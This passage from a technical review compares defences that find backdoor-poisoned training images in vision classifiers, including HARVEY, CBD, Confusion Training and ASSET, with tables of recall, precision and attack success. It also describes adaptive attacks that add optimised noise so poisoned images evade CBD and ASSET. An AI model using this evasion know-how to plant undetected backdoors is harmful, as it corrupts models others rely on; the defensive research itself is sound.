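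If η is below 1 − 1/K (90% for ten classes), the factor in front of R is positive, so the classifier with the lowest loss on correct labels also has the lowest loss on the noisy ones. This result doesn't apply to HARVEY, because HARVEY never trains on the reverse loss and an attacker who relabels everything as "airplane" doesn't spread the errors evenly.

### What HARVEY finds on CIFAR-10

Zhao and Wressnegger report an average recall of 99.71% and an average precision of 65.96% across six attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18. The poison rate was 10%, except for the clean-label attack CL, which poisoned half of the target class, or 5% of the dataset. The numbers of clean images and the false positive rates below are calculated from the published recall and precision.

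| Attack | Recall | Precision | Clean images flagged | False positive rate | Clean accuracy, undefended → HARVEY | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 55.69% | 3,978 | 8.8% | 93.80% → 93.34% | 0.56% |
| Trojan | 99.82% | 74.57% | 1,702 | 3.8% | 93.58% → 93.96% | 0.93% |
| Blend | 100% | 69.79% | 2,164 | 4.8% | 94.01% → 93.37% | 0.58% |
| CL | 99.92% | 60.72% | 1,616 | 3.4% | 94.25% → 93.52% | 0.49% |
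| Dynamic | 100% | 67.62% | 2,394 | 5.3% | 93.62% → 93.11% | 0.77% |
| WaNet | 98.54% | 67.37% | 2,386 | 5.3% | 93.36% → 93.56% | 1.22% |

In the Blend case, HARVEY flagged all 5,000 poisoned images. Its precision was 69.79%, so it must have flagged 5,000 ÷ 0.6979, or about 7,160, images in total. About 2,160 of these were clean, which is 4.8% of the 45,000 clean images. The final classifier no longer had the backdoor, and its clean accuracy fell by 0.64 percentage points.

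HARVEY differs from ABL's isolation step in its higher recall. ABL's step finds at most a tenth of the poisoned images at this rate, while HARVEY missed more than a handful only in the WaNet run. There it missed about 73, or 0.17% of the retained data, which were too few to implant a working backdoor.

The results were similar on other networks. WideResNet-16-1, which is much smaller than ResNet18, gave an average recall of 99.69% and an average precision of 67.44%. Across VGG11, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, WaNet on VGG11 had both the highest attack success rate, 2.15%, and the largest drop in clean accuracy, from 88.95% to 86.42%. Zhao and Wressnegger also made each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes the target in turn, and the results differed only slightly.

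### Why the target class loses clean images

A scoring model trained to learn only the backdoor learns a rule about the trigger and a strong bias towards one label. By the later rounds, most of its training images are labelled "airplane", and the unlearning step penalizes it for classifying other images correctly. Favouring "airplane" for any image is the easiest way to reduce both losses.

This preference can make HARVEY flag clean airplanes, but not clean frogs. If the model answers "airplane" to a clean frog, the probability of the frog's own label is low, so its score is high and HARVEY keeps it. For a clean airplane, the same answer matches the label, so the score is low even though the image has no trigger. In the extreme case, a model that answered "airplane" to every image would achieve 100% recall on the poison but would also flag every clean airplane.

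Zhao and Wressnegger confirm that most clean images of the target class are still flagged after the twentieth round, and that training without the second split gives poor clean accuracy. Clean accuracy also fell when they used the scoring model from the ninth round for the second split instead of the one from the first, because by then the loss on clean airplanes was low too.

The extreme version also gives a baseline for precision. Zhao and Wressnegger draw the poisoned images from all ten classes, so about 4,500 clean airplanes remain. Flagging everything labelled "airplane" would catch 5,000 poisoned images and 4,500 clean ones, a precision of 53%. HARVEY's precision is hardly better on BadNets, at 56%, but it is better on Blend, at 70%. HARVEY has to work out which class is the target, but at a poison rate of 10% that class has more than twice as many images as any other, so counting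 the labels would reveal it in a balanced dataset like CIFAR-10.

Some of the 3,978 clean images that HARVEY flagged in the BadNets run probably came from classes other than airplane. If nearly all of them had been airplanes, the final classifier would have had only about 500 clean airplanes to train on, and its overall accuracy would probably have dropped by more than the 0.46 points it did.

If the target class supplies most of the false positives, precision should rise when that class is a smaller part of the data. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes of 500 each. With 10,000 poisoned images, flagging every clean image in the target class would still leave precision at about 95%. HARVEY's precision on this dataset was between 95.5% and 99.5% for BadNets, Trojan, Dynamic and WaNet. Among the dirty-label attacks, only Blend fell below that range, at 89.5%. That implies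 HARVEY flagged about 1,175 clean images, more than twice the size of the target class, so most of them must have come from other classes.

### Which parts of the method matter

The unlearning step makes the largest difference. Zhao and Wressnegger removed it and repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with ResNet18. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

| Attack | Full HARVEY | No unlearning | Cross-entropy, cut at 5.0 | Symmetric cross-entropy, cut at 5.0 |
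|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.34% / 0.56% | 86.69% / 1.58% | 89.85% / 0.23% | 90.90% / 0.16% |
| Blend | 93.37% / 0.58% | 88.12% / 2.53% | 87.82% / 3.01% | 93.01% / 0.61% |
| Dynamic | 93.11% / 0.77% | 80.92% / 7.16% | 88.44% / 0.58% | 92.76% / 0.68% |
| WaNet | 93.56% / 1.22% | 80.89% / 8.14% | 84.07% / 0.08% | 89.82% / 0.26% |

Without unlearning, clean accuracy fell by 5 to 13 points. In the early rounds, many of the suspects are still clean images, so a model trained on them also learns part of the real task. It then gives high probability to the labels of many other clean images, and HARVEY discards those images. The effect was largest for Dynamic and WaNet. Their triggers vary from image to image or distort the picture only slightly, so the network probably has to learn more general features to recognise them.

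HARVEY is more sensitive to its settings than its main results suggest. It was stable with γ below 0.015, but at 0.02 the scoring model no longer fitted the Dynamic and WaNet samples closely enough, and the unlearning step then pushed some of them out of the flagged set. With λ at 0.015 or more, either clean accuracy or the split got worse. Both settings default to 0.01. As with ABL's γ, a defender can't tune them by watching attack success. Zhao and Wressnegger ran these checks on CIFAR-10 with one network. The number of epochs per round matters less, since using six instead of ten made the split only slightly less precise.

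They also tried a final training stage that uses the clean set and the flagged images without their labels. This lowered attack success below 0.5% on all four attacks and left clean accuracy about the same. The stage took six times as long as ordinary training, so they left it out.

At a poison rate of 20%, attack success stayed at or below 1.64%, but clean accuracy was between 1.2 and 4.0 points lower than at 10%. Zhao and Wressnegger report that HARVEY also removed the backdoor at rates below 10% while preserving clean accuracy. Those tests measure the final classifier. Precision, the share of discarded images that are poisoned, is likely to be much lower at these lower rates. With 500 poisoned images instead of 5,000, the scoring model could still confuse them with about 4,950 clean airplanes. If HARVEY caught every poisoned image and discarded 2,160 clean ones, as it did for Blend, precision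 would be 19%.

HARVEY always starts by marking half of the dataset as suspect, so it risks removing many good images when the dataset is clean. On unpoisoned data, clean accuracy fell from 93.87% to 93.79% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, and from 58.35% to 57.78% on Tiny-ImageNet. The largest drop was 1.3 points, on the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB with WideResNet-16-1. These drops are small, but they don't show how many images HARVEY removed.

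On one graphics card, HARVEY took 0.95 hours to run on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training and 0.56 for ABL. On Tiny-ImageNet, it took 5.68 hours, compared with 3.19 for ordinary training. The search for poison takes up a little over half of HARVEY's time, and the rest is spent training the final classifier, which the defender would have to do anyway. A defender who trains several models on the cleaned dataset needs to run the search only once.

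### CBD: using one backdoored model to steer another

A defender can make use of a backdoored model without deleting any training samples. *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes causality-inspired backdoor defence (CBD), which trains two networks. The first trains normally on the poisoned dataset for about five epochs, by which time its loss is close to zero on poisoned samples but not on clean ones. CBD then freezes it and trains the second network, which the defender will use, on the same data for 100 epochs, with the first as a guide to what the second should avoid learning.

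The guidance comes partly from a weight on each sample's loss:

w = ℓ₁ / (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)

where ℓ₁ is the sample's loss under the frozen network and ℓ₂ its loss under the network in training. Take a patched frog labelled "airplane", with a loss of 0.01 under the frozen network and 2.3 under the new one. Its weight is 0.004, so the new network all but ignores it. A clean frog with a loss of 1.2 under the frozen network starts with a weight of 0.34. As the new network learns frogs and its loss falls to 0.1, the weight rises to 0.92.

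The weight offers less protection if the new network also learns the backdoor. Once its loss on the patched frog has also fallen to 0.01, the weight is 0.5. CBD therefore adds a penalty on the mutual information between the two networks' internal representations, which measures how much one representation reveals about the other. A small third network receives pairs of representations, one from each network, and learns to tell whether both come from the same image. The new network is trained to make this impossible, which makes it less likely to encode the trigger that dominates the frozen network. A further penalty keeps the new network's representations small, so that they hold little beyond what the labels require.

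Zhang and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poison rate with WideResNet-16-1. Average attack success fell from 99.65% to 1.60%, and clean accuracy rose from 85.14% to 87.00%. Even with half the dataset poisoned, attack success was 1.47% for BadNets and 8.75% for WaNet. Training took only 11% to 17% longer than usual.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to defeat CBD by adding faint noise to the poisoned images, optimised to keep the network's loss on them high so that the first network wouldn't learn the backdoor in time. BadNets with this noise succeeded 99.6% of the time without a defence and 4.3% of the time with CBD. They think the noise failed because the attacker had fitted it to one network and the defender trained another from scratch.

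CBD did much worse when Zhao and Wressnegger retested it. On the same dataset and network, the Blend attack succeeded 85.1% of the time, compared with 2.0% in the original paper. With ResNet18, Dynamic succeeded 69.1% of the time and WaNet 32.7%. One possible cause is the length of the first network's training, which Zhao and Wressnegger describe as sensitive to the attack. Both teams chose among three, five and eight epochs based on accuracy on ordinary images, which doesn't show whether the first network has learned the trigger. Zhang and colleagues say CBD's results are weaker on WaNet because its slight warp is harder for the first network to learn, which leaves the second network less to steer away from.

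HARVEY and CBD rely on the same early difference in learning speed, but HARVEY does far more to enlarge it. CBD's first network gets a few epochs of normal training and, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, may still learn part of the real task. Like ABL, CBD protects one model and leaves the dataset poisoned, but it discards no clean images and only gives less weight to those the first network learned easily.

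### Learning the backdoor or learning the real task

A defender could instead train a model on the real task and keep the samples that fit it. DBD and D-ST, two earlier defences that need no reference set, try to collect clean samples in a similar way. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao et al., 2023) divides the training data into a clean pool and a polluted pool and updates both throughout training.

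Zhao and Wressnegger argue that it is better for a model to learn the backdoor than the real task because the backdoor is easier to learn. A model of the real task is never perfect, so some clean images will always have a high loss, and poisoned images with false labels end up among them, as they did with Turner and colleagues' classifier. A model of the backdoor has only one simple pattern to learn, and difficult clean images aren't mistaken for poisoned ones because they have a high loss, like other clean images.

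If this is right, a small network should be nearly as good a detector as a large one. HARVEY's average recall on CIFAR-10 was 99.7% with both WideResNet-16-1 and the larger ResNet18, while D-ST's was 39% with the smaller network and 85% with the larger. This is good evidence that a detector based on the backdoor depends less on the network's capacity.

The comparison is less convincing as evidence about the two approaches in general. DBD always puts half the dataset in the suspect group, so its precision can't exceed 20% when 10% of the data is poisoned, whatever its model has learned. Zhao and Wressnegger also compared HARVEY only with defences that need no clean data, which excluded the method of Gao et al., the closest alternative on the clean side.

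The argument also assumes that the real task is much harder than the backdoor. Traffic signs are easier to classify than the photographs in CIFAR-10, and Zhao and Wressnegger found that this weakened CBD on GTSRB, because CBD's first network learned the signs as well as the trigger. With WideResNet-16-1, Blend succeeded 97.2% of the time against CBD, and average clean accuracy fell from 96.65% without a defence to 90.77%. HARVEY kept average clean accuracy at 96.77% and attack success below 1% for all six attacks. Its precision was 68% on Blend, 91% on BadNets and 90% on Trojan, so its scoring model also learned some clean signs.

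## Preventing the model from fitting clean samples

HARVEY mistakenly flags clean images when its scoring model learns part of the real task or a bias towards the target class. A defender who has some trusted images can address this by making the real task impossible to learn. If the model can't fit clean images, any sample it still fits is probably poisoned. Qi and colleagues used this idea to build a detector called Confusion Training.

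### How Confusion Training works

The defender needs a clean reference set, by default 2,000 images for CIFAR-10. One round of Confusion Training has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the suspect data, so that it learns both the real task and the backdoor.
2. Draw one batch of suspect images, with their labels, and one batch of trusted images. Give every trusted image a random wrong label.
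3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce a combined loss on the two batches.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 6,000 iterations, drawing new wrong labels each time.

The combined loss is

[ℓ(suspect images, their labels) + (λ − 1) · ℓ(trusted images, wrong labels)] / λ

where ℓ is the usual cross-entropy. Qi and colleagues set λ to 20, so the wrongly labelled images have 95% of the weight and the suspect images 5%. After the last round, the defender flags every sample whose label the network still predicts, though only in classes that a separate screening step finds suspicious.

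In the running example of patched frogs labelled "airplane", the trusted frogs are labelled "truck" at one step and "ship" at another, so the network stops associating frogs with the label "frog". It then misclassifies the clean frogs in the suspect data, and the defender keeps them. None of the trusted images has the patch, so they don't contradict the rule that the patch means "airplane". The network can still predict "airplane" for the patched frogs, and the defender flags them.

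The trusted images also include airplanes, which always get some label other than "airplane", so a model that predicted "airplane" for everything would have a high loss on them. This counteracts the bias that makes HARVEY flag so many clean images of the target class.

The defender has to know which labels are wrong for each trusted image, but the images don't need to come labeled. The network from ordinary training can predict their true labels, because a backdoored model still classifies clean images accurately, and an occasional wrong prediction does little harm.

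### Choosing the wrong labels

If each trusted image kept the same wrong label throughout, the network could memorise all 2,000 of them. It could then fit the suspect data as well, and the defender would flag the whole dataset. New labels at every step prevent this because the network has no fixed labels to memorise.

The random labels also have to exclude the true one. Otherwise the network would learn to spread its predictions evenly across the ten classes and would match a clean image's label about one time in ten. Qi and colleagues exclude the true label to make the network worse than random on clean images, which can lower the false positive rate below 1/C, where C is the number of classes.

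A simple calculation suggests that excluding the true label from the random labels matters even more than that. Suppose the network can't tell trusted frogs from clean frogs in the suspect data, and both batches contain the same share of frogs. The suspect data gives "frog" a weight of 0.05, and the trusted images divide a weight of 0.95 equally among the nine wrong labels. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match these weights, which makes "frog" the least likely answer at 0.05, compared with about 0.106 for each other class. If the random labels could include the true one, "frog" would get 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145 and every other class 0.095, so the network would classify clean frogs correctly and the defender would flag them.

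By the same calculation, λ has to be larger than the number of classes. GTSRB has 43 classes, so with λ at 20, the true label gets 0.05 and each wrong label only about 0.023. Confusion Training would therefore depend on its later rounds to remove clean signs from the training data.

### Concentrating the poison over six rounds

Qi and colleagues run six rounds. After each of the first five, they rank the entire dataset by loss and keep only the samples with the lowest loss for the next round. On CIFAR-10, they keep 25,000 images, then 10,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500.

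If the attacker has poisoned 150 images, or 0.3% of the dataset, and all of them survive every cut, their share of the training data rises as follows:

| Round | Training images | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 25,000 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 15% |
| 6 | 500 | 30% |

Each round therefore strengthens the backdoor and leaves fewer clean images for learning the real task. A poisoned image that drops out in one round can return in the next, because each ranking covers all 50,000 images. The small final set doesn't limit recall the way ABL's isolated 1% does, because the defender uses it only to train the last network and then applies that network to the whole dataset.

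The later rounds take little time because they train on so few images. For CIFAR-10, the whole procedure took 150 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 77 minutes for a detector that trains a single ordinary network.

### Whether a chosen training procedure can do worse

Qi and colleagues also give a general argument for changing how the scoring model learns. Most earlier detectors train a network in the ordinary way and then look for signs of poison in it. Let φ be the property of each sample that the defender measures on the trained network, ξ the rule that turns this measurement into a decision, and A ordinary training on the dataset D. The best recall that an ordinary detector can reach is

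Q = max over ξ of TPR(φ, A(D), ξ), with FPR ≤ ε

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and ε is the highest false positive rate that the defender accepts. If the defender can also choose the training procedure A*, the best possible recall becomes

Q* = max over ξ and A* of TPR(φ, A*(D), ξ), with FPR ≤ ε

Qi and colleagues conclude that Q* ≥ Q, meaning that the best available training procedure does at least as well as ordinary training. This is true by definition, because Q* is a maximum over a set of procedures that includes ordinary training.

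The inequality compares the best choice on each side, so it guarantees nothing about Confusion Training or any other particular procedure. A defender cannot find that best choice, because measuring recall requires knowing which samples are poisoned. A particular procedure can easily weaken the signal that ordinary training would have preserved.

Qi and colleagues' other theoretical result concerns Confusion Training, but for a much simpler model. It assumes two classes, each a cloud of points around its own centre, and a linear classifier with many more dimensions than samples. With high probability, there is then some number of training steps after which recall is almost 100% and the false positive rate is almost zero. The theorem doesn't provide a way to recognise that point, and they stress that it provides no security guarantee for deep networks.

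### The original results

Confusion Training found between 96.0% and 100% of the poisoned images for each of the 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, with false positive rates from 0.3% to 3.5%. Most of the attacks poisoned only 0.3% of the dataset, and three used cover samples or similar tricks to evade detectors. After retraining on the filtered data, no attack succeeded more than 3.7% of the time. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Confusion Training flagged 2.2% of the images.

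For BadNets, at a 0.3% poison rate, the filter flagged all 150 poisoned images and about 500 clean ones, a false positive rate of 1.0% and a precision of 23%. For WaNet, which poisoned 5% of the dataset, precision was about 94%.

ABL did much worse under the same conditions. Dynamic, ISSBA and the three evasive attacks still succeeded against it more than 95% of the time. Qi and colleagues attribute the evasive attacks' success to their cover samples, which make the trigger harder to learn and so remove the early drop in loss that ABL relies on. Confusion Training requires only that the network can still fit the trigger once the real task is spoiled, not that it learns the trigger first.

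To test that requirement, Qi and colleagues tried an attack in which the trigger shifts every image to the next class, so the false label depends on the true one. Recall fell to 86.6% for this attack and was 83.6% for another that uses rotation as its trigger and adds no foreign pattern to the image. After filtering, each attack succeeded less than 8% of the time.

Confusion Training also worked on much larger datasets. On the full ImageNet, with 1.3 million images and a 1% poison rate, recall was at least 99.5% for three attacks and the false positive rate was about 0.1%. Qi and colleagues suggest that a harder real task helps the defender, because clean images are harder for the network to memorise while the wrong labels disrupt its learning. On 600,000 records describing Windows programs, some of them malware, recall was at least 99.8% and the false positive rate was 3.0%.

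Confusion Training depends heavily on the choice of network. ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 gave stable results, but VGG16 and DenseNet121 varied widely and often failed, even though Qi and colleagues tuned the settings for each network. They think the method needs a network that is easy to train. VGG16 lacks the shortcut connections between layers that make ResNet18 easy to train, and DenseNet121 is very deep. HARVEY kept attack success low on DenseNet121 and on VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16, so not every method that trains a special scoring model has this problem.

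The number of trusted images matters too, and with only 250 of them Confusion Training flags far more clean images.

### Two retests with complete failures

Other researchers have since tested Confusion Training on attacks that the original tests didn't include, and it sometimes found no poison. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gave it 1,000 trusted images and reported an average recall of 83.5% over seven attacks on CIFAR-10. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave it 300 trusted images, 30 per class, and reported an average recall of 80.27% and a false positive rate of 2.84% over twelve attacks.

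The table compares these retests with the original results, which used 2,000 trusted images. Each cell gives recall, then the false positive rate. The poison rates differ between the tests. TaCT is a partial backdoor that uses cover samples, and BPP's trigger is a slight reduction in the number of colours.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | 2,000 trusted images | 1,000 trusted images | 300 trusted images |
|---|---|---|---|
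| BadNets | 100% / 1.0% | 99.0% / 3.7% | 95.2% / 4.0% |
| Blend | 100% / 1.6% | 98.1% / 4.5% | 100% / 1.0% |
| WaNet | 96.5% / 0.3% | 95.8% / 2.6% | 96.8% / 3.2% |
| ISSBA | 100% / 0.7% | 96.6% / 4.4% | 98.2% / 1.9% |
| CL | 100% / 0.7% | 100% / 9.0% | 100% / 1.0% |
| SIG | 100% / 0.3% | – | 99.4% / 3.3% |
| TaCT | 100% / 1.5% | – | 82.7% / 5.0% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 96.2% / 3.5% | – | 0% / 5.6% |
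| BPP | – | – | 0% / 1.6% |
| Narcissus | – | 0% / 5.5% | – |

Confusion Training either found most of the poisoned samples or missed all of them, and the low averages come almost entirely from the complete misses. Without those, average recall is 97.5% in the first retest and 96.3% in the second, not far below the original 99.0%.

The screening step is a likely reason for this pattern. Confusion Training flags samples only in classes that screening marks as suspicious, so if screening misses the target class, recall is zero however well the network separates poisoned samples from clean ones. Another experiment by Pan and colleagues is consistent with this explanation: when they fine-tuned only the last layer of an existing network on data with a 20% Blend attack, Confusion Training flagged no samples.

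The smaller reference sets can't explain the gap on their own. Qi and colleagues found 92.7% of the Adaptive-Blend images with just 250 trusted images. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Yang and colleagues had 3,000 trusted images, but recall was zero against three of the nine attacks and averaged 61.95%. Bad luck is also an unlikely explanation, because Yang and colleagues averaged each figure over ten runs, and an average of zero means recall was zero in every run.

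Some triggers probably conflict with how Confusion Training works. Pan and colleagues argue that it misses the Narcissus trigger because that trigger consists of features typical of the target class. If the trigger resembles ordinary airplane features, training on wrongly labelled trusted airplanes weakens the model's response to the trigger along with its ability to recognize airplanes. This explanation fits BPP less well, since recall against it was zero on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but 99.1% on Tiny-ImageNet.

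The fixed settings may be another cause. When Pan and colleagues poisoned half of CIFAR-10, Confusion Training missed all 25,000 poisoned images for both BadNets and Blend. They suspect that its settings suit only low poison rates. Low rates are also risky because the suspect batch gets only 5% of the weight. If 1% of that batch is poisoned, the poison gets about 0.05% of the weight in the first round, so the network could forget a weak trigger before later rounds concentrate the poisoned samples.

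Both retests appear in papers that propose a rival detector, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. The failures are still a serious problem, because a defender who doesn't know which images are poisoned would find it hard to tell them from successful runs. Against Adaptive-Blend, for example, Confusion Training flagged about 2,750 clean images and none of the 500 poisoned ones.

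### ASSET: opposite goals for trusted and suspect data

Pan and colleagues designed ASSET to avoid these failures. It also uses trusted images to stop the scoring model from treating clean samples like poisoned ones, but it does so without wrong labels. ASSET lowers a loss on the trusted images and raises the same loss on the suspect data:

minimise (average loss on trusted images) − (average loss on suspect images)

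Clean suspect images resemble the trusted ones, so the two goals roughly cancel out for them. The loss on poisoned images rises because nothing counteracts the increase. ASSET therefore flags high-loss samples, whereas ABL, HARVEY and Confusion Training look for samples the model fits well.

The loss can work without labels. A network computes one raw score per class before it converts the scores to probabilities, and ASSET uses the variance of those scores:

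(1/k) · Σ (score of class i − average score)²

Here k is the number of classes. Lowering this loss makes the class scores equal, while raising it makes some classes score higher than others. If the suspect data has labels, ASSET uses cross-entropy for the suspect images instead, because this separates the samples faster.

This simple version fails in two situations. If very few samples are poisoned, they hardly affect the average loss, so training does little to raise their loss. If the network needs many epochs to learn the trigger, it also memorises which images are trusted and which are suspect, and so gives clean suspect images a high loss too.

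ASSET deals with both problems by first picking out the samples in each batch that look most poisoned. It trains a very small network on the outputs of an ordinary backdoored network to label trusted images 0 and suspect images 1. The small network can confidently label poisoned images, which appear only among the suspects, but not clean images, which appear in both groups. ASSET then raises the loss only on the samples with unusually confident outputs.

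ASSET had an average recall of 95.8% over the seven CIFAR-10 attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.5%. Its lowest recall was 90.7%, on WaNet, where it also flagged 8.1% of the clean images. It found 23 of the 25 Narcissus images, and attack success after retraining fell from 99.7% to 9.7%. With half of the dataset poisoned, it missed four BadNets images and eight Blend images out of 25,000.

ASSET doesn't need labels, so it also works for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns general features from unlabelled images before anyone trains it on a specific task. Its average recall there was 95.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best of five older detectors that Pan and colleagues adapted to this setting.

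Pan and colleagues support the approach with a general result from statistics. The smallest possible error in telling two distributions apart is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the distributions don't overlap. Triggered images almost never occur naturally, so a perfect detector should exist. Like Qi and colleagues' inequality, this result doesn't show that a particular method will find such a detector.

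An attacker who knows every detail of ASSET can weaken it. Pan and colleagues added noise calculated to lower each poisoned image's loss under a trained copy of the detector. Recall fell from 99.5% to 60.6% on BadNets and from 92% to 36% on Narcissus. Most of this effect disappeared when the defender used a different network from the one the attacker had planned for, although the false positive rate then rose to 47% for one attack.

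### Strengthening the trigger's effect on the network

A defender can also strengthen the backdoor without interfering with the real task. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) first measures how much a trigger changes the activity of the neurons that respond to it most. Across several attacks, detectors and poison rates, the size of this change correlated at 0.71 with how well detectors separated poisoned samples from clean ones. Weak backdoors are therefore harder to find, but backdoor strength explains only about half of the variation in detection performance.

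The defender can't raise the poison rate or make the trigger more visible, so Zhang and colleagues change the training algorithm. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which other researchers developed to improve accuracy on new data, solves

min over θ of max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + e)

where θ is the network's weights, L the training loss, and e a small change to the weights of size at most ρ. At each step, the algorithm looks for the small change that would raise the loss most, then updates the weights to lower the loss at that point. The network ends up with weights that still work well after slight changes.

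In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this strengthened the response of neurons that already responded to the trigger and weakened the response of many other neurons. They also prove that, in a two-layer network, one such update on a poisoned sample increases the activity of certain trigger-related neurons more than an ordinary update would. The proof doesn't cover a full training run or a deep network.

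Sharpness-aware training also makes clean samples vary more, which could produce false positives. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescale the network's internal features to reduce the influence of those that vary most among clean samples, then pass the rescaled features to an existing detector. Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, mostly at a 5% poison rate, average recall rose by 3 to 86 percentage points, depending on which of five detectors they used. Beatrix, which looks for unusual combinations of neuron activity, improved the most, from 14% to 99%.

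The gain for Beatrix was far smaller when Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with fewer trusted images and mostly lower poison rates:

| Dataset | Beatrix, ordinary training | Beatrix, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.2% / 3.9% | 83.2% / 5.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.4% / 3.7% | 68.8% / 5.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 53.7% / 10.6% | 77.8% / 5.0% |

Each cell again gives recall, then the false positive rate. On CIFAR-10, ordinary Beatrix already found 81% of the poison, compared with 14% in the original tests, so there was much less room to improve. Sharpness-aware training reduced recall for several attacks, including from 96% to 73% on Blend and from 100% to 75% on CL. So a training change that helps on average can make the same detector worse against a particular attack, and Qi and colleagues' inequality doesn't rule this out.

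The method also works poorly when the model barely learns the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues found that average recall stayed below 60% at a poison rate of 0.1%. The attacks succeeded only 31.8% of the time at that rate.

### Planting a backdoor for the defence

Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023), in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, let the network learn both the real task and the attacker's backdoor, but add a second backdoor, called a non-adversarial backdoor (NAB), that switches the first one off. The defender stamps a small set of suspicious samples and replaces their labels with a best guess at the true ones. The network then trains on the whole dataset as usual and learns to ignore the attacker's trigger when the stamp is present. Once the network is in use, the defender adds the stamp to every input.

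NAB needs to detect only some of the poisoned samples, so it can use a precise detector with low recall, such as ABL's isolation step. But its protection depends on the stamp, and like ABL, it leaves the dataset poisoned.

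## Turning scores into decisions

ABL and NAB need only a few samples that are almost certainly poisoned, but a filter has to classify every sample in the dataset. The defender must therefore choose a cut-off score. Even a detector that ranks every poisoned image above every clean one can discard thousands of clean images if the cut-off is too low.

### Removing a fixed share

The simplest rule is to flag a set share of the dataset, taking the samples with the most suspicious scores. This fixes most of the false positives in advance. If the defender flags a share s and the poison rate π is smaller than s, then

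maximum precision = π / s

If 10% of the dataset is poisoned and the defender flags half of it, precision can be at most 20%. On CIFAR-10, the defender would flag 25,000 images to catch at most 5,000 poisoned ones, with a false positive rate of at least 44%. If only 1% is poisoned, precision can be at most 2%. Flagging a share smaller than the poison rate limits recall instead, as can happen with ABL, which flags 1%. Only a share equal to the poison rate avoids both limits, and the defender doesn't know that rate.

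DBD, from *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022), splits the dataset in half by loss. It first trains a network for 1,000 epochs without labels, so that similar-looking images get similar internal representations. A patched frog labelled "airplane" should then lie among the frogs. DBD next trains only the last layer, with labels, for ten epochs. The patched frog gets a high loss because its label differs from its neighbours' labels. DBD treats the half with the highest loss as suspect and uses it without labels in the final training.

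*Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples* (Chen, Wu and Wang, 2022) introduced D-ST, which instead measures how far an image's internal representation moves when the image is rotated and distorted. The representation comes from a backdoored network trained for a few epochs. Poisoned images move further because the network has overfitted to the trigger and responds to it less once it is rotated. The patched frog leaves the cluster of poisoned images and lands near the other frogs, while a clean frog moves much less. D-ST treats the 20% of images that move least as clean, the 5% that move most as poisoned, and the rest as uncertain.

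Zhao and Wressnegger measured how well both methods split CIFAR-10 with ResNet18. The table covers the five attacks with a 10% poison rate.

| Attack | DBD precision | DBD recall | D-ST precision | D-ST recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 17.1% | 85.5% | 45.5% | 100.0% |
| Trojan | 11.1% | 55.6% | 89.0% | 99.5% |
| Blend | 8.4% | 41.9% | 14.6% | 98.6% |
| Dynamic | 8.4% | 42.1% | 45.2% | 89.2% |
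| WaNet | 17.2% | 85.8% | 29.2% | 23.6% |

DBD's precision is one fifth of its recall in every row because it always flags half of the images. Its low recall is the more serious problem. Flagging half of the images at random would catch 50% of the poison, and DBD caught less than that on Blend and Dynamic. Its recall on the clean-label attack CL was 50.5%, no better than chance, which is unsurprising because those poisoned images have their true labels and lie among other images of their class.

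On Tiny-ImageNet, DBD's average recall was 1.4%. For the five dirty-label attacks, more than 19% of the samples in the half of the data it kept were poisoned, almost twice the rate in the original dataset. A rule that always keeps half of the data can concentrate the poison if the ranking is wrong.

The D-ST figures don't match its fixed shares. Zhao and Wressnegger say they counted both the poisoned and uncertain groups as flagged. That would be 80% of the dataset, which would cap precision at 12.5%. But the published precision and recall imply that D-ST flagged between 8% (WaNet) and 68% (Blend) of the images. The figures are therefore poor evidence about the 20% and 5% cut-offs.

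Tests have also produced conflicting results on whether DBD stops attacks on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* reports attack success rates below 2% for BadNets, Blend, WaNet and CL. Qi and colleagues measured rates below 5% for eight of 11 attacks, but 50% for SIG and about 89% for CL and Dynamic. When Chen and colleagues compared DBD with D-ST, seven attacks succeeded against DBD 96% of the time on average. The tests used different poison rates, from 0.3% for most of Qi and colleagues' attacks to 10% in the D-ST comparison.

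A defender can also base the share on an estimate of the poison rate. Spectral Signatures, a 2018 method, ranks the images in each class by how far their representations lie along the class's main direction of variation, then removes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned images from every class. With 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, that is 225 images from each of ten classes, or 2,250 in total. At least 2,100 of them must be clean, which is 4.2% of the clean images. Qi and colleagues measured false positive rates of 4.2% to 4.5% for attacks of this size, as expected from the number of images removed.

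### Using a fixed value or the predicted label

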